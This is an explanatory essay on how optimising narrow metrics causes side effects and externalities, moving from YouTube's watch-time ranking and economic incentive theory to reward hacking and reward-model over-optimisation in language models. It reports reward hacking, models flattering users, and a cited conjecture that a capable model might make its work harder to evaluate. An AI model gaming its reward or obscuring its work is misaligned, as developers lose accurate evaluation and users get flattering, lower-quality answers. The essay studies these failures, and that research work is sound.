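# Externalities from optimising narrow objectives in markets, platforms and machine learning

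## Metrics, side effects and externalities

A narrow objective is a single measured quantity that stands in for something broader and harder to measure. Examples include a company's profit, the hours people spend watching a video site, and the numerical reward used to train a language model. People choose such quantities because they can count them and act on them. When an organisation or a computer program works hard to raise the number, it also changes other things. Some of these changes are welcome, many are not, and some affect people who had no part in choosing the number. Economists, education researchers, management scholars and computer scientists have each studied these changes, mostly under different names.

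### A feed that ranks by watch time

Until 2012, YouTube's recommendation system favoured videos that attracted clicks, which rewarded uploaders whose thumbnails promised more than their videos delivered. YouTube then changed the ranking to favour videos that lengthened the whole viewing session, including any later videos. The company reasoned that if people watch more, it "signals to us that they're happier with the content they've found". It added that more watching also gave its partners more chances to earn revenue.

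Watch time here is the *metric*, or proxy, which is the measured quantity that a system pushes up. The *target* is what the person or body that set the metric wanted it to represent. According to the company, the target was happy viewers, though revenue looks like a second target, and watch time may well track it more closely. An *unmeasured value* is something people care about that does not enter the metric, such as a viewer's sleep or the truth of what the viewer learns. A value counts as unmeasured even if the company records it but leaves it out of the ranking. A *side effect* is any change in an unmeasured value, good or bad, that comes from optimising the metric, whoever bears it. For example, YouTube reports in a later account of its recommendation system that views fell by 20% as soon as watch time was introduced, a drop the company was willing to accept.

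*Optimisation pressure* is how hard the system pushes the metric. In a feed, it grows with the number of videos the software can choose among, the weight it gives to watch time and the number of rounds of adjustment. It also grows when the same metric governs more of the site, as happened when YouTube extended the change from suggested videos to search results. Uploaders also pushed the metric, some by shortening their videos so that viewers would finish a larger share, and others by padding theirs to collect more minutes. YouTube warned both groups that this might backfire.

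Watch time also proved an incomplete measure of what viewers valued. In the later account, the engineer admits to staying up late watching random videos when he could have been learning a language. So YouTube began asking viewers to rate videos from one to five stars, and it counts only the time spent on videos with four or five stars as "valued watchtime". Fortune (2019) dates a change in the algorithm towards "satisfaction" to 2016 and describes a newer internal metric called "quality watch time". More recently, PPC Land quoted Beaupré, a YouTube director, on viewers who sit through a video waiting for a payoff that never comes. "No metric on its own is a good indicator of value," he said. YouTube's current help page lists long-term viewer satisfaction as one of two goals.

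Each revision added something to the metric that the previous one had left out, but satisfaction is still incomplete. YouTube concedes that a viewer may be delighted with a video claiming that the Earth is flat, and it uses separate accuracy ratings to demote such videos. Its satisfaction surveys also leave out people who never open the site.

The best-known statements of the general problem date from the mid-1970s. Kerr (1995), *On the folly of rewarding A, while hoping for B*, updates a 1975 article by the management scholar Steven Kerr about organisations that reward one behaviour while wanting another. One of his cases is an American insurer that gave ordinary staff a 4% rise and outstanding staff 5%, but withheld the whole rise from anyone absent or late three times in six months, and so got attendance instead of the performance it hoped for. Also in 1975, the economist Charles Goodhart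 told a conference in Sydney that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once someone tries to use it for control. Central banks had been trying to control whichever measure of the money supply had tracked national income most steadily, and the relationship then broke down worst for the measures they had chosen. Goodhart recalls in *Goodhart's law* (2018) that he meant the line as a joke with some limited observation behind it. Marilyn Strathern later gave it its best-known form: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Her "target" is the metric people must meet. The psychologist Donald Campbell went further in a 1976 paper, reprinted as Campbell (2011), arguing that the more a social indicator counts in decisions, the more people will corrupt it and the more it will distort the activity it was supposed to monitor. Only the claim about distortion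 concerns side effects proper, and Campbell called his evidence for it "predominantly anecdotal". A mismatch between what is rewarded and what is wanted is not always a mistake. Boettger and Greer (1994), in *On the Wisdom of Rewarding A While Hoping for B*, replied to Kerr that organisations often have to serve two contradictory goals at once.

### Who bears the cost

In *The Economics of Welfare*, the economist Arthur Pigou described what economists now call an externality. A provides a paid service to B and in doing so also helps or harms other people, but A cannot charge them for the help and they cannot make A pay for the harm. Suppose the last pound that A invests returns *p* to A and *e* to everyone else, with *e* negative if they lose, so that society's return is *p* + *e*. A keeps investing as long as *p* exceeds what the pound would earn elsewhere, regardless of *e*. Too much money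 therefore goes into activities that harm bystanders and too little into activities that help them. Pigou proposed that the state correct this by taxing the harmful activities and subsidising the helpful ones.

An *externality* is a side effect that falls on people outside the transaction or organisation that chose the metric. Losses to the organisation itself or to its users are not externalities. Kerr's insurer, which paid for attendance and got little else, bore the loss itself, and the viewer who regrets an evening on YouTube is a party to the transaction. The difference matters because it largely determines who will fix the problem. The insurer can rewrite its own rules and gain by doing so. The viewer can leave or give the video one star, which gives the platform some commercial reason to notice, but a bystander can neither change the rules nor apply that pressure.

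Other writers define externalities more broadly. Korinek and Balwit (2022), in *Aligned with Whom?*, include any uncompensated effect on people who did not agree to it, such as customers whom a system manipulates into buying. Kulynych, Troncoso and colleagues (2018), in *POTs*, also include harm to users, and give a formal definition. Let *B* be the true benefit of a system to everyone it affects and *B̂* the provider's estimate of that benefit. The externality is the difference in *B* between the design a well-meaning provider would choose if it knew *B* and the design it chooses using *B̂*. For one class of smoothly curved benefit functions, this difference grows roughly with the square of the error in *B̂*, so doubling the error roughly quadruples the loss.

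The wide definition is defensible, since a viewer never agreed to the ranking rule and has probably never seen it, but it groups people who can leave with people who cannot. *Questioning the assumptions behind fairness solutions* (Overdorf, Kulynych and colleagues, 2018) illustrates the problem with its list of seven "common externalities". One is disregard for non-users, as when the navigation app Waze sends traffic down streets whose residents have no way of giving it feedback. Some of those residents began reporting road closures to divert the cars. Another is *reward hacking*, in which a system earns a high reward in a way that defeats the reward's purpose, which usually harms the developer first.

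Losses that arrive through prices are a harder case. Korinek and Balwit count the fall in wages when AI systems displace workers as a side effect. Pigou argued that when a better machine makes a product cheaper, buyers gain whatever the owners of the old machines lose, so society as a whole is no worse off. His argument settles the effect on the total, but some people still lose, and a study of who bears a side effect has to record their losses.

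### Aligned with the operator or with society

Korinek and Balwit make a second distinction, independent of the first. A system has *direct alignment* if it pursues goals consistent with those of its operator, regardless of its effects on others. It has *social alignment* if its goals are consistent with those of society, taking into account everyone it affects. In their hypothetical example, a developer named Mark builds a recommender to maximise engagement on a social network and finds that it increases political polarisation. If Mark is dismayed, direct alignment has failed because he gave the system too narrow a goal. If he carries on regardless, social alignment has failed, since the system has done what he wanted.

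The software harms the same people in both versions, but the remedy depends on Mark's attitude. If he is dismayed, he needs better engineering, and if he is indifferent, he needs a law, a tax or some other pressure from outside. Overdorf and colleagues object that AI safety researchers tend to treat such harms as design accidents, overlooking the possibility that the operator chose the objective knowing what it would do. It is hard for outsiders to tell an accident from a knowing choice until the operator has learned of the harm, and then the best evidence is what the operator does next.

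Korinek and Balwit point out that no voting rule or formula reliably turns many people's preferences into one complete ranking of outcomes for society, so they apply social alignment only where there is broad agreement. Most societies, for example, allow a firm to take customers from a rival, even though this harms the rival.

### Four cases

A paper mill that discharges waste into a river is the textbook example of an externality. The mill's metric is profit, which is what its owners want, so the metric matches the target. The loss falls on people who fish downstream and have no part in the sale of paper. If the mill bought the fishery, the loss would appear in its own accounts, so whether a harm is external depends on where the organisation's boundary lies. In a similar example from Pigou, rabbits kept as game by one occupier overrun a neighbour's land, and the neighbour bears the loss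 uncompensated unless the two are landlord and tenant, who can settle the matter in the rent.

Campbell describes an experiment in Texarkana that led to teaching to the test. Private contractors taught children who had fallen behind, for a fee that depended on each pupil's gain in test scores, and they taught the answers to questions on the final test. They defended this by saying that the agreed goal was a higher score on that test, which was an accurate description of the metric. Most of the damage fell on those inside the arrangement, namely the schools, which had wanted learning, and the pupils, who were the users. An employer who later trusted the scores would be an outsider. Campbell thought that tests could be good indicators under ordinary teaching. Once they became the goal, the scores became less informative and the teaching got worse, but only the worse teaching is a side effect.

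When users regret the time they spend on a feed, they are the first to bear the loss. If YouTube is sincere in saying that it does not want viewers to regret their time, the loss is also a failure of direct alignment. The same wasted evening would not be a failure for a company that wanted only advertising revenue. The loss becomes an externality when it affects someone else, such as a colleague who covers for the viewer the next morning.

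Side effects can also be beneficial. Pigou gives the example of a householder whose front-door lamp also lights the street. He thought scientific research was the most important case, since discoveries spread to people who never paid for them. Like the mill's waste, these benefits are externalities, and they also lead to a misallocation, with too few lamps and too little research. Feeds can have good side effects too. The YouTube engineer says recommended videos helped his son understand linear algebra better, a benefit that watch time does not record. Because the benefit went to a user, it was a side effect but not an externality.

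### What markets, platforms and model training optimise

In a market the metric is profit, and nobody runs the optimisation as a whole. Owners press managers to raise profit, managers try out products, prices and methods and keep what pays, and firms that lose money for long enough close or change hands. On a platform the company picks the metric. Its software scores the available videos or posts for each user and shows the highest-scoring ones, and its engineers try new versions of the software on live users and keep those that raise the metric. In model training the developer picks the metric and a computer carries out the optimisation.

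A language model is a program with billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters. Given some text, it assigns a probability to every word, or piece of a word, that could come next. Developers first train it on an enormous body of text. After each batch of predictions, the training procedure slightly adjusts every parameter in the direction that would have made the actual next words more probable. The metric at this stage is prediction error, and the resulting model can continue almost any text but does not reliably answer questions.

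*Fine-tuning* is further training on a smaller set of examples that the developer picks for a purpose. To make an assistant, the developer might use several thousand conversations in which people wrote the kind of answer they wanted, and the model learns to imitate those answers.

In *reinforcement learning*, the model writes its own answers to a question, without needing examples to copy. Each answer receives a score, called the *reward*, and the training procedure adjusts the model's parameters to make answers like the high-scoring ones more probable. The reward can come from comparing the answer to a mathematics problem with a known solution, or from running tests on a piece of code.

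No such check exists for advice or an essay, so developers often train a second model, the *reward model*, to predict what people would prefer. Raters compare pairs of answers to the same question. The reward model gives each answer a score *r*, and training adjusts the scores until they fit the raters' choices, usually by the rule that the probability of a rater preferring answer *a* to answer *b* is

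1 / (1 + e^−(*r*(*a*) − *r*(*b*))).

If two answers have equal scores, raters should be equally likely to prefer either, and if *a* leads by two points, about 88% of raters should prefer it. YouTube similarly uses a model to predict the star ratings viewers would have given in its surveys, because most viewers never fill one in. The company keeps some real responses out of the training data to check the predictions. Both systems optimise a predicted rating, and the rating is itself a proxy, since people can approve of an answer or a video that does them no good.

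Many developers also use a penalty to limit optimisation at this stage. Training then maximises the model's average reward minus β × *D*, where *D* measures how far the model's answers have drifted from those it gave before reinforcement learning began, and the developer sets β. Developers can therefore raise optimisation pressure in at least two ways, by training for more steps or by lowering β.

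## How limited effort moves to what is measured

A teacher whose bonus depends on a test of basic skills has limited hours in the week, so each hour she adds to test practice is an hour less for essays, discussion or anything else that might make her pupils curious. This movement of limited effort or resources from unmeasured to measured qualities is called *displacement*. It can happen even if the teacher doesn't cheat, as the Texarkana contractors did, and even if the test is a good one. Displacement also differs from the statistical effect of selecting high scorers, which can change other traits even if nobody redirects effort. Economists modelled displacement around 1990, and AI researchers have since adapted their models to machines.

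### Workers with several tasks

In earlier models of incentive pay, the worker had a single task, and the main drawback of a strong bonus was that it made the worker's income depend on luck. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, gave the worker several tasks, some of which the employer cannot measure. The employer pays a wage plus a bonus proportional to measured performance, and the worker divides effort among the tasks, weighing the bonus against the burden of the effort. The bonus therefore affects which tasks the worker focuses on as well as how hard they work.

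One of their examples is a teacher with two tasks. A test measures the teaching of basic skills (task 1) with some noise, and nothing measures the teaching of higher-order thinking (task 2). The best bonus rate for test results is

(*B*₁ − *B*₂ × *C*₁₂/*C*₂₂) / (1 + *R*).

*B*₁ and *B*₂ are what the school gains from a little more effort on tasks 1 and 2. *C*₁₂ is how fast the teacher's personal cost of extra work on one task rises with work on the other, and *C*₂₂ is how fast the cost of extra work on task 2 rises with work already done on it. The ratio *C*₁₂/*C*₂₂ is the effort the teacher takes away from task 2 for each unit added to task 1. *R* is zero if the test is noise-free and otherwise grows with the noise and with the teacher's dislike of risk.

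Suppose both tasks are worth 1 to the school, the test has no noise, and each unit of effort added to basic skills takes half a unit from thinking skills. The best bonus rate is then 0.5 instead of 1. If each added unit takes more than one unit from thinking skills, the formula gives a negative bonus, which would reward lower scores. Teachers can easily make pupils score worse, so the school's best choice may be to pay no bonus, even with a perfectly reliable test.

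This correction depends on who bears the loss. The school weakens the bonus because it is worse off when thinking skills suffer. If the loss fell entirely on outsiders, *B*₂ would be zero for the employer and the correction would drop out of the formula. Displacement would then be an externality, and the employer would have no reason of its own to weaken the bonus.

Holmstrom and Milgrom also describe an extreme case, a contractor remodelling a house. The homeowner can easily check whether the work finishes on time, but not whether the contractor is courteous and attentive to detail, and without that attention the job is worth nothing. For a fixed wage, the contractor will willingly work a certain number of hours and does not mind how those hours are divided between speed and care, so the homeowner can ask for a sensible mix. Any bonus for punctuality, however small, leads the contractor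 to put all the effort into speed, which makes the job worthless. The best contract is therefore a fixed wage, even if the contractor does not mind risk. Commercial construction contracts often contain deadline clauses, which Holmstrom and Milgrom explain by the work being more standardised, so that the buyer can specify and monitor its quality.

Besides weakening the bonus, an employer can put the easily measured tasks in one job and the rest in another, with a strong bonus only for the first. The employer can also forbid competing activities, such as private business in office hours. Holmstrom and Milgrom see the rigid rules of bureaucracies as a reasonable response to work that is hard to measure. A third option is to give the worker ownership of whatever the metric leaves out. Owners of fast-food franchises keep at least 90% of their sales, while managers of company-owned stores typically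 receive no explicit bonus on sales or profit. In the model, the franchisee can have the stronger incentive because the franchisee bears the loss in value if the store is neglected.

### Metrics that point away from the target

In a 1992 paper, the economist George Baker considered workers who know better than their employer which actions will raise the metric and which will help the employer. A strong bonus draws these workers to actions that raise the metric with little effort. *Distortion and Risk in Optimal Incentive Contracts* (Baker, 2002) describes a performance measure by its distortion and the risk it puts on the worker.

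Gibbons (2001), in *Incentives Between Firms (and Within)*, gives a simple model of the distortion. A worker takes two actions in amounts *a*₁ and *a*₂. Leaving out noise, the worker's true contribution is *f*₁*a*₁ + *f*₂*a*₂, and the metric is *g*₁*a*₁ + *g*₂*a*₂. If we draw (*f*₁, *f*₂) and (*g*₁, *g*₂) as arrows, the best bonus rate is the length of the first divided by the length of the second, times the cosine of the angle between them. The ratio of lengths only corrects for units. The cosine is 1 when the arrows point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles, in which case paying for the metric achieves nothing.

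*Performance measure congruity in linear agency models with interactive tasks* (Budde, 2006) shows that if the worker does not mind risk, the square of this cosine is the share of the attainable surplus that the metric preserves. For example, if both actions contribute equally but the metric counts only the first, the angle is 45 degrees and the parties lose half the surplus.

A single number can therefore be a perfect metric for any number of actions, provided it gives each its proper weight. But a metric that correlates strongly with the target can still encourage the wrong actions. Gibbons points out that a division's earnings and its firm's share price may rise and fall together because the business cycle moves both. A manager whose bonus depends on earnings can still raise them by neglecting the long term, which the share price reflects.

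Gibbons assumes that the two actions do not compete for the worker's attention. The worker ignores the second action when the metric omits it, but a bigger bonus does not draw effort away from that action, because it was already getting none. So a worker can neglect an unmeasured task without having shifted effort away from it. To know whether the bonus caused the neglect, an employer has to find out how much effort the task received before the bonus.

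### An objective that leaves things out

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) examines what happens if an AI system pursues an incomplete objective without limit. The paper describes the world by a list of attributes, and people are better off with more of any of them. Limited resources prevent all the attributes from increasing together, and each has a minimum value. A person gives the system a proxy that includes only some of the attributes, and the system increases the proxy step by step.

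They prove in Theorem 1 that if this process settles down, every unmentioned attribute ends at its floor. Otherwise, the robot could still improve the proxy by lowering an unmentioned attribute slightly and using the freed resources to raise a mentioned one, so the process would not have settled. The theorem does not establish how bad the final state is. If the floors are harmless, that state may even be the best available.

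Theorem 2 gives two conditions under which optimising an incomplete proxy causes unlimited loss. First, for any level of human welfare, the feasible states that reach it must form a closed and bounded set. Roughly, this means that pushing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or worse than that level. This holds, for instance, when each attribute adds less and less welfare per unit of resource as it grows, given some technical conditions. Second, at least one attribute that the proxy omits must have a low enough minimum value. If both conditions hold, optimisation eventually takes welfare below any given level. This is true of every incomplete proxy that rises with the attributes it mentions, and of every method of optimising it. If the first condition fails, a robot could maximise at least one incomplete proxy while welfare kept returning to an acceptable level.

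Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate the model with a recommender that has four attributes: advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and community well-being. Welfare is the sum of the four, and their squares may add up to at most 100. The proxy includes only revenue and engagement. Suppose the feed starts with 1 unit each of revenue and engagement and 7 each of diversity and well-being, so welfare is 16. As the recommender raises revenue and engagement together and cuts diversity and well-being together, welfare climbs to 20, when all four attributes equal 5. Someone who watched only this far would conclude that the metric worked. Welfare then falls to 14.1, when no diversity or well-being is left.

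The paper presents the recommender as a case of Theorem 2, but the loss here is limited because the recommender stops cutting diversity at zero. A negative number has a positive square, so going below zero would use resources instead of freeing them.

The early gains are an instance of Theorem 3. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell define an attribute's *sensitivity* as the welfare gained from a small increase in it, divided by the resources the increase uses. The feed starts with so little revenue and engagement that they are seven times as sensitive as diversity and well-being. If the proxy consists of the most sensitive attributes, and the robot never sacrifices anything without a gain in the proxy, then any small improvement in the proxy also improves welfare. Without the condition on sacrifices, this is not guaranteed, and the only safe choice is to switch the robot off at once.

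Two remedies follow from the model. One is to make the robot hold every unmentioned attribute fixed, so that any gain in a suitable proxy is a gain in welfare. The other is to revise the proxy as the world changes, always choosing whichever attributes are then the most sensitive. YouTube revised its metric in roughly this way, though nothing ensured that the company added what mattered most. Revision works only if the robot changes the world little between revisions. Combining the two remedies leads to the best possible state, but they require knowledge that would already solve most of the problem. Holding attributes fixed requires a robot that can recognise everything it must not disturb, and choosing by sensitivity requires a person who knows what each attribute is worth.

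### An index of distortion

Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, apply Holmstrom and Milgrom's argument to language models and try to use it to make a forecast. Their premises are that the quality of an answer has more dimensions than the evaluation covers, that the model's behaviour responds to the evaluation, and that the model divides limited effort among the dimensions of quality. They also assume diminishing returns.

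Let *w* be the weight the developer really places on a quality and *r* the weight the reward gives it, with *r* = 0 for an unmeasured quality. The model behaves as if it gave the quality an effective weight of λ*r* + (1 − λ)*w*, where λ runs from 0 to 1 and records how far the reward, as opposed to the developer's real aims, drives behaviour. The *distortion index* is the effective weight divided by the true one:

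*D* = λ × *r*/*w* + (1 − λ).

This *D* is unrelated to the measure of drift in the training penalty. Unmeasured qualities all have the lowest value, 1 − λ. The main proposition is that each receives less effort than under the ideal allocation, which lowers total value. Wang and Huang call this reward hacking, which stretches the term, since a model can neglect one quality without defeating the purpose of the reward.

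Suppose a developer wants a coding assistant to write code that passes tests, copes with unusual inputs and is readable, and values these three qualities equally. The reward measures only the first. The assistant has 12 units of effort, and the output on each quality is the square root of the effort spent on it. With λ = 0.5 and a reward weight of 4 on passing tests, the effective weights are 2.5, 0.5 and 0.5. Because output is the square root of effort, the assistant does best by dividing its effort in proportion to the squares of these weights, which is 25 to 1 to 1.

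| Quality | Ideal effort | Effort under the metric | Ideal output | Output under the metric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passing tests | 4 | 11.1 | 2 | 3.33 |
| Unusual inputs | 4 | 0.44 | 2 | 0.67 |
| Readability | 4 | 0.44 | 2 | 0.67 |
| Total | 12 | 12 | 6 | 4.67 |

Measured quality rises by two thirds, but total value falls by 22%. The share of value remaining, 4.67/6, equals the cosine of the angle between the true and effective weights, as in Baker's geometry. In Budde's model, the share is the square of the cosine because a poor metric also reduces total effort. The loss grows smoothly with λ, without a threshold. Total value is 5.50 at λ = 0.25 and 3.46 at λ = 1, when all the effort goes into passing tests.

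Wang and Huang claim that *D* predicts the direction and relative severity of distortion before deployment. A developer would list the qualities that matter, estimate their true weights by asking experts or users, and find the reward weights by differentiating the reward model or by varying answers and seeing how the score changes. The developer would then rank the qualities by *D* and add monitoring or adjust the reward where *D* is unusually high or low. The ranking depends only on *r*/*w*, but estimating the size of the distortion also requires λ, which is estimated by comparing the model's behaviour with and without evaluation.

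Wang and Huang state that a quality with a higher *D* receives more effort, but this is reliable only if the true weights are equal. Suppose an unmeasured quality matters six times as much as a measured one, and *D* is 0.5 for the unmeasured quality and 2 for the measured one. If output grows with the square root of effort and the budget is 12 units, the unmeasured quality gets 8.3 units and the measured one 3.7. The ideal split would be 11.7 and 0.3. Here *D* ranks the qualities by how much effort they receive relative to the ideal, which is more useful to know than which receives more.

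They also state that a measured quality gets too much effort whenever its *D* is above 1, and too little whenever it is below. That cannot be right with a fixed budget, since extra effort for one quality has to come from another. The right benchmark is a kind of average of all the indices. Suppose the developer adds unusual inputs to the reward with a weight of 1.5. The three indices become 2.5, 1.25 and 0.5, and effort becomes 9.3, 2.3 and 0.4. Unusual inputs get less than their ideal 4 units despite an index above 1, because passing tests has a much higher one. With equal true weights and square-root output, the benchmark is the root mean square of the indices, which is 1.64 here.

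A more serious difficulty is that *D* can rank the measured qualities but has the same value for every unmeasured one. It predicts that all the unmeasured qualities will suffer, but not which will suffer most, which is what a developer worried about side effects would most like to know.

The claim that distortion is inevitable also requires a stronger premise than the one stated: some qualities must have no influence on the score at all. An evaluation can have fewer dimensions than quality and still reflect all of it. For example, a score that added up every quality with its true weight would be a single number but would cause no distortion. Wang and Huang object that a single score allows optimisation in only one direction, but in this case it would be the right direction. The stronger premise often holds in practice, but it has to be checked case by case.

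Wang and Huang extend the argument to models that use tools, since each pair of tools can interact in ways that need checking. If every pair interacts, 10 tools bring at least 55 qualities to check and 20 tools at least 210. A developer who adds one check per tool would cover at most 18% of them with 10 tools and under 10% with 20. Wang and Huang conclude that distortion grows without bound. But the loss need not grow as the share of qualities covered falls if most of the new qualities hardly matter. They also conjecture that a sufficiently capable model would begin to spend effort on making its work harder to evaluate, though they say they have not proved this.

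Wang and Huang leave testing to future work. They show that the index fits two tendencies of language models, flattering users and writing at unnecessary length, but other researchers had already documented both, so neither counts as a forecast. One proposed experiment would give the same model more and more tools and measure the qualities nobody rewards, which should get worse.

### How far the premises hold

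Improving one quality worsens another because the budget is assumed to be fixed. In the coding example, each unmeasured quality gets 1/27 of the effort, so the budget would have to grow ninefold, to 108 units, before either got back to 4. Developers sometimes increase the computation behind an answer by more than that. With 108 units, the unmeasured qualities would still fall short of the new ideal of 36 units each, but users would see no decline. Wang and Huang prove only that the unmeasured qualities end up worse than they could be, not that they end up worse than before.

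It is also unclear what effort means for a language model. Wang and Huang treat it as computation. This definition fits careful checking or a long search better than it fits tone, because a polite answer need not take more computation than a rude one. If a reward for confident answers makes a model disclose less of its uncertainty, a shortage of computation is probably not the cause.

Displacement can be avoided even when the resource is fixed. *Misaligned Agents* (Chaigneau and Sahuguet, 2026) models a manager who divides a fixed resource between a well-measured aim and a poorly measured one. A bigger bonus for the poorly measured aim would invite gaming, so the firm does better to hire a manager who cares about that aim more than the firm does, and to pay a strong bonus for the well-measured one. In the coding example, an assistant that cared five times as much as the developer about each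 unmeasured quality would go back to spending 4 units on everything. The model might explain why some firms that profess environmental goals barely reward their executives for meeting them. It predicts weaker environmental bonuses for executives who care more about the environment, which researchers could check.

The premise that tasks are substitutes matters even more, because without it the side effect can reverse. Holmstrom and Milgrom acknowledge that most of their results assume every activity competes equally with every other. In their formula for the teacher, *C*₁₂ is negative if work on basic skills makes thinking skills easier to teach. A bonus for basic skills then also increases the teaching of thinking skills, which are not measured, so the school should pay a higher bonus. Budde gives an example in which only the first of two tasks is valuable to the employer but the metric counts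 both equally. The metric preserves half the surplus if the tasks are independent, but three quarters if each makes the other easier, because the best plan then already includes some of the second task.

In the coding example, optimising the metric can improve an unmeasured quality if work on passing tests also helps the program cope with unusual inputs. Suppose each unit of effort on tests counts as half a unit on unusual inputs. The ideal plan is now to spend 8.9 units on tests, 3.1 on readability and nothing directly on unusual inputs. Under the metric, the assistant spends 11.6 on tests and 0.4 on readability. Compared with the ideal plan, output on unusual inputs rises by 14%, from 2.11 to 2.41, while readability falls from 1.75 to 0.60. The total loss is 6%, compared with 22% before.

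Wang and Huang accept that such spillovers weaken their result, but maintain that under-investment persists as long as some unmeasured quality is imperfectly tied to all the measured ones. In this example, under-investment persists in readability. But the two unmeasured qualities move in opposite directions, even though the index is 0.5 for both. To predict the direction, a developer would have to know how work on the measured quality affects each of the others, which they cannot learn by studying the reward model.

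Spillovers can also be harmful. The paper mill from the earlier example pollutes the river without diverting effort from looking after it, so a model of divided effort does not account for the damage. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's framework can describe the damage if clean water is one of the attributes that the mill uses up to make paper.

Whether the loss is unlimited depends on how low the unmentioned attributes can fall. In the coding example, output cannot fall below zero, so total value never drops below 3.46. Theorem 2 applies only where an unmentioned attribute can become very bad before it stops falling, which is plausible for a person's health but less so for the layout of a page. Laws and contracts can limit the loss by raising the lowest level an attribute can reach, for example with a minimum safety standard. Theorem 1 still applies, so a system that keeps optimising, and whose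 objective counts safety only as far as the law requires, will end up exactly at the minimum.

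## How selecting on a score changes other traits

A feed that ranks posts by engagement can fill up with false stories even if every author keeps writing as before, as long as the posts it favours happen to be false. *Selection* means keeping or copying whatever scores highest, along with any traits that accompany a high score. Unlike displacement, selection requires only options that differ and a rule for choosing among them, so it can change the mix of posts on a site, or of firms in an industry, without changing any individual post or firm.

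### The best of a thousand

A publisher receives 1,000 manuscripts and buys the one that its reader scores highest. Each score is the manuscript's true value plus the reader's error. Suppose value and error are independent and both follow a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The winning score then averages about 4.6, but the winner's true value averages only about 2.3, because a manuscript usually needs a favourable error as well as a high value to beat 999 others. Value and error vary equally, so each contributes half of the winning score on average.

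This is over-selection, in which choosing the top score also means choosing a large error. It does little damage here, because a publisher that knew how much of a score is typically error could halve every score and get what it expected on average, and a longer search would still find a better book. But the error may be related to another trait. If the reader's mistakes come from a weakness for lurid plots, the winner will be about 2.3 standard deviations more lurid than the average manuscript, even though no author made a plot more lurid to please the reader.

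The outcome changes if the error has a *heavy tail*, meaning that extreme values become rare more slowly than any exponential decline. For example, about one error in 200 exceeds 10 under Student's t distribution with two degrees of freedom, while practically none does under the normal distribution.

| Manuscripts read | Winner's average value, normal error | Winner's average value, heavy-tailed error |
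|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.1 | 0.7 |
| 1,000 | 2.3 | 0.1 |
| 1,000,000 | 3.4 | 0.004 |

With the heavy-tailed error, the publisher does worse choosing from 1,000 manuscripts than from ten. In a large pile, the winner is nearly always a manuscript that the reader greatly overrated, and its value is no better than average.

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves a general version. It considers the options whose score exceeds a threshold, as that threshold rises without limit. If error is independent of value and has a sufficiently heavier tail, the average value of the remaining options falls back to that of the whole population. If the tail of the error is thinner than any exponential and value has no ceiling, their average value grows without limit. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) also finds that the outcome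 depends on the tail. It distinguishes a weak form of Goodhart's law, in which over-optimising a metric is useless for the true goal, from a strong form, in which it is harmful. In the publisher example, the winner is never worse on average than a manuscript picked at random. It could be worse only if value and error were linked, for example if lurid chapters raised the reader's score and also spoiled the book.

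The penalty that developers use to keep a language model close to its starting point also fails when rewards have a heavy tail. Kwa and colleagues prove that, in this case, a model can reach an arbitrarily high average reward with an arbitrarily small drift from that starting point. For example, suppose the chance that an answer's reward exceeds *t* is 1/*t*². A model that gives an answer with a reward above a million once in every 100,000 attempts raises its average reward by at least 10. Its drift, as the penalty measures it, is about 0.00015. If rewards followed the standard normal distribution, the same drift could raise the average by less than 0.02. Users would notice almost no improvement, because 99,999 answers in 100,000 are the same as before.

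Kwa and colleagues tested whether real rewards behave like this in two reward models, the larger of which had 7 billion parameters. They scored 30,000 strings of random text fragments and 16,000 passages written by a language model. The rewards for the passages looked roughly normal, and only one of the tests on random strings was ambiguous. They also searched directly for text with an extreme reward. The best text they found was so improbable that a model producing it 1% of the time would have a drift of 13, while its average reward would rise by roughly 0.02. These results are reassuring about those two models, though they measure the tail of the reward and only indirectly that of the error. Developers can also rule out the problem by capping the reward. However, the favourable theorems assume that error and value are independent, which Kwa and colleagues say seems untrue in practice.

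### Four forms of Goodhart's law

Goodhart's law covers several ways a metric can diverge from its target. In 2018, David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant sorted them into four forms, which *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) summarises.

*Regressional* Goodhart occurs when the metric correlates imperfectly with the target, so a very high score overstates the target's true value. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of drafting a basketball team on height alone, and describes this form as the easiest to beat because ordinary statistics can correct for it.

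In *extremal* Goodhart, optimisation pushes the metric beyond the range in which anyone had observed its relationship to the goal. A viewer who watches for an hour may well be happier than one who watches for five minutes, but one who watches for ten hours may be unable to sleep. *Embedded Agency* describes this form as harder to anticipate because behaviour changes sharply as the system grows stronger.

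*Causal* Goodhart occurs when the metric and the target are correlated but the metric does not cause the target. For example, long answers may be better on average because informed writers have more to say, but padding an answer would not improve it. *Adversarial* Goodhart occurs when somebody games the metric, as when YouTube uploaders stretched their videos to collect more watch time.

A forecaster can predict the regressional form from existing data. Predicting the causal form takes an experiment, such as lengthening some answers and asking people whether the longer versions are better. For the extremal form, the forecaster needs data collected outside the usual range, and for the adversarial form, they have to guess what other people, or a capable model, will think of.

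### Over-optimised reward models

The best-known measurements in language models come from *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), by Leo Gao and colleagues. Human ratings are expensive, so they used a large reward model in place of human raters. They trained smaller reward models on its labels, then optimised a language model against these proxies. As optimisation continued, the proxy's score kept rising, while the large model's score rose at first and then fell.

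The gain in the large model's score followed a regular curve under each method. Let *d* be the square root of the drift from the starting model. The gain was close to *d*(*a* − *cd*) when the language model wrote *n* answers and the proxy picked the best, and close to *d*(*a* − *c* log *d*) under reinforcement learning. The constants *a* and *c* differ between the two methods and change smoothly with the size of the proxy. The gain peaks at half the value of *d* at which it returns to zero under the first formula, and at about 37% of that value under the second.

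Later studies, surveyed in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026), found a rise and fall in other kinds of training as well. Rafailov and colleagues found it in methods that learn directly from people's preferences without a separate reward model, sometimes before training had completed one pass through the data. Khalaf and colleagues showed that it is inevitable for a broad class of methods that choose among finished answers. Wolf and colleagues slowed the decline by retraining the reward model on fresh feedback between rounds, but each round achieved less than the one before. Reward models that reason before giving a score did better than others in validation tests, but their advantage shrank, and often reversed, once a language model was trained against them.

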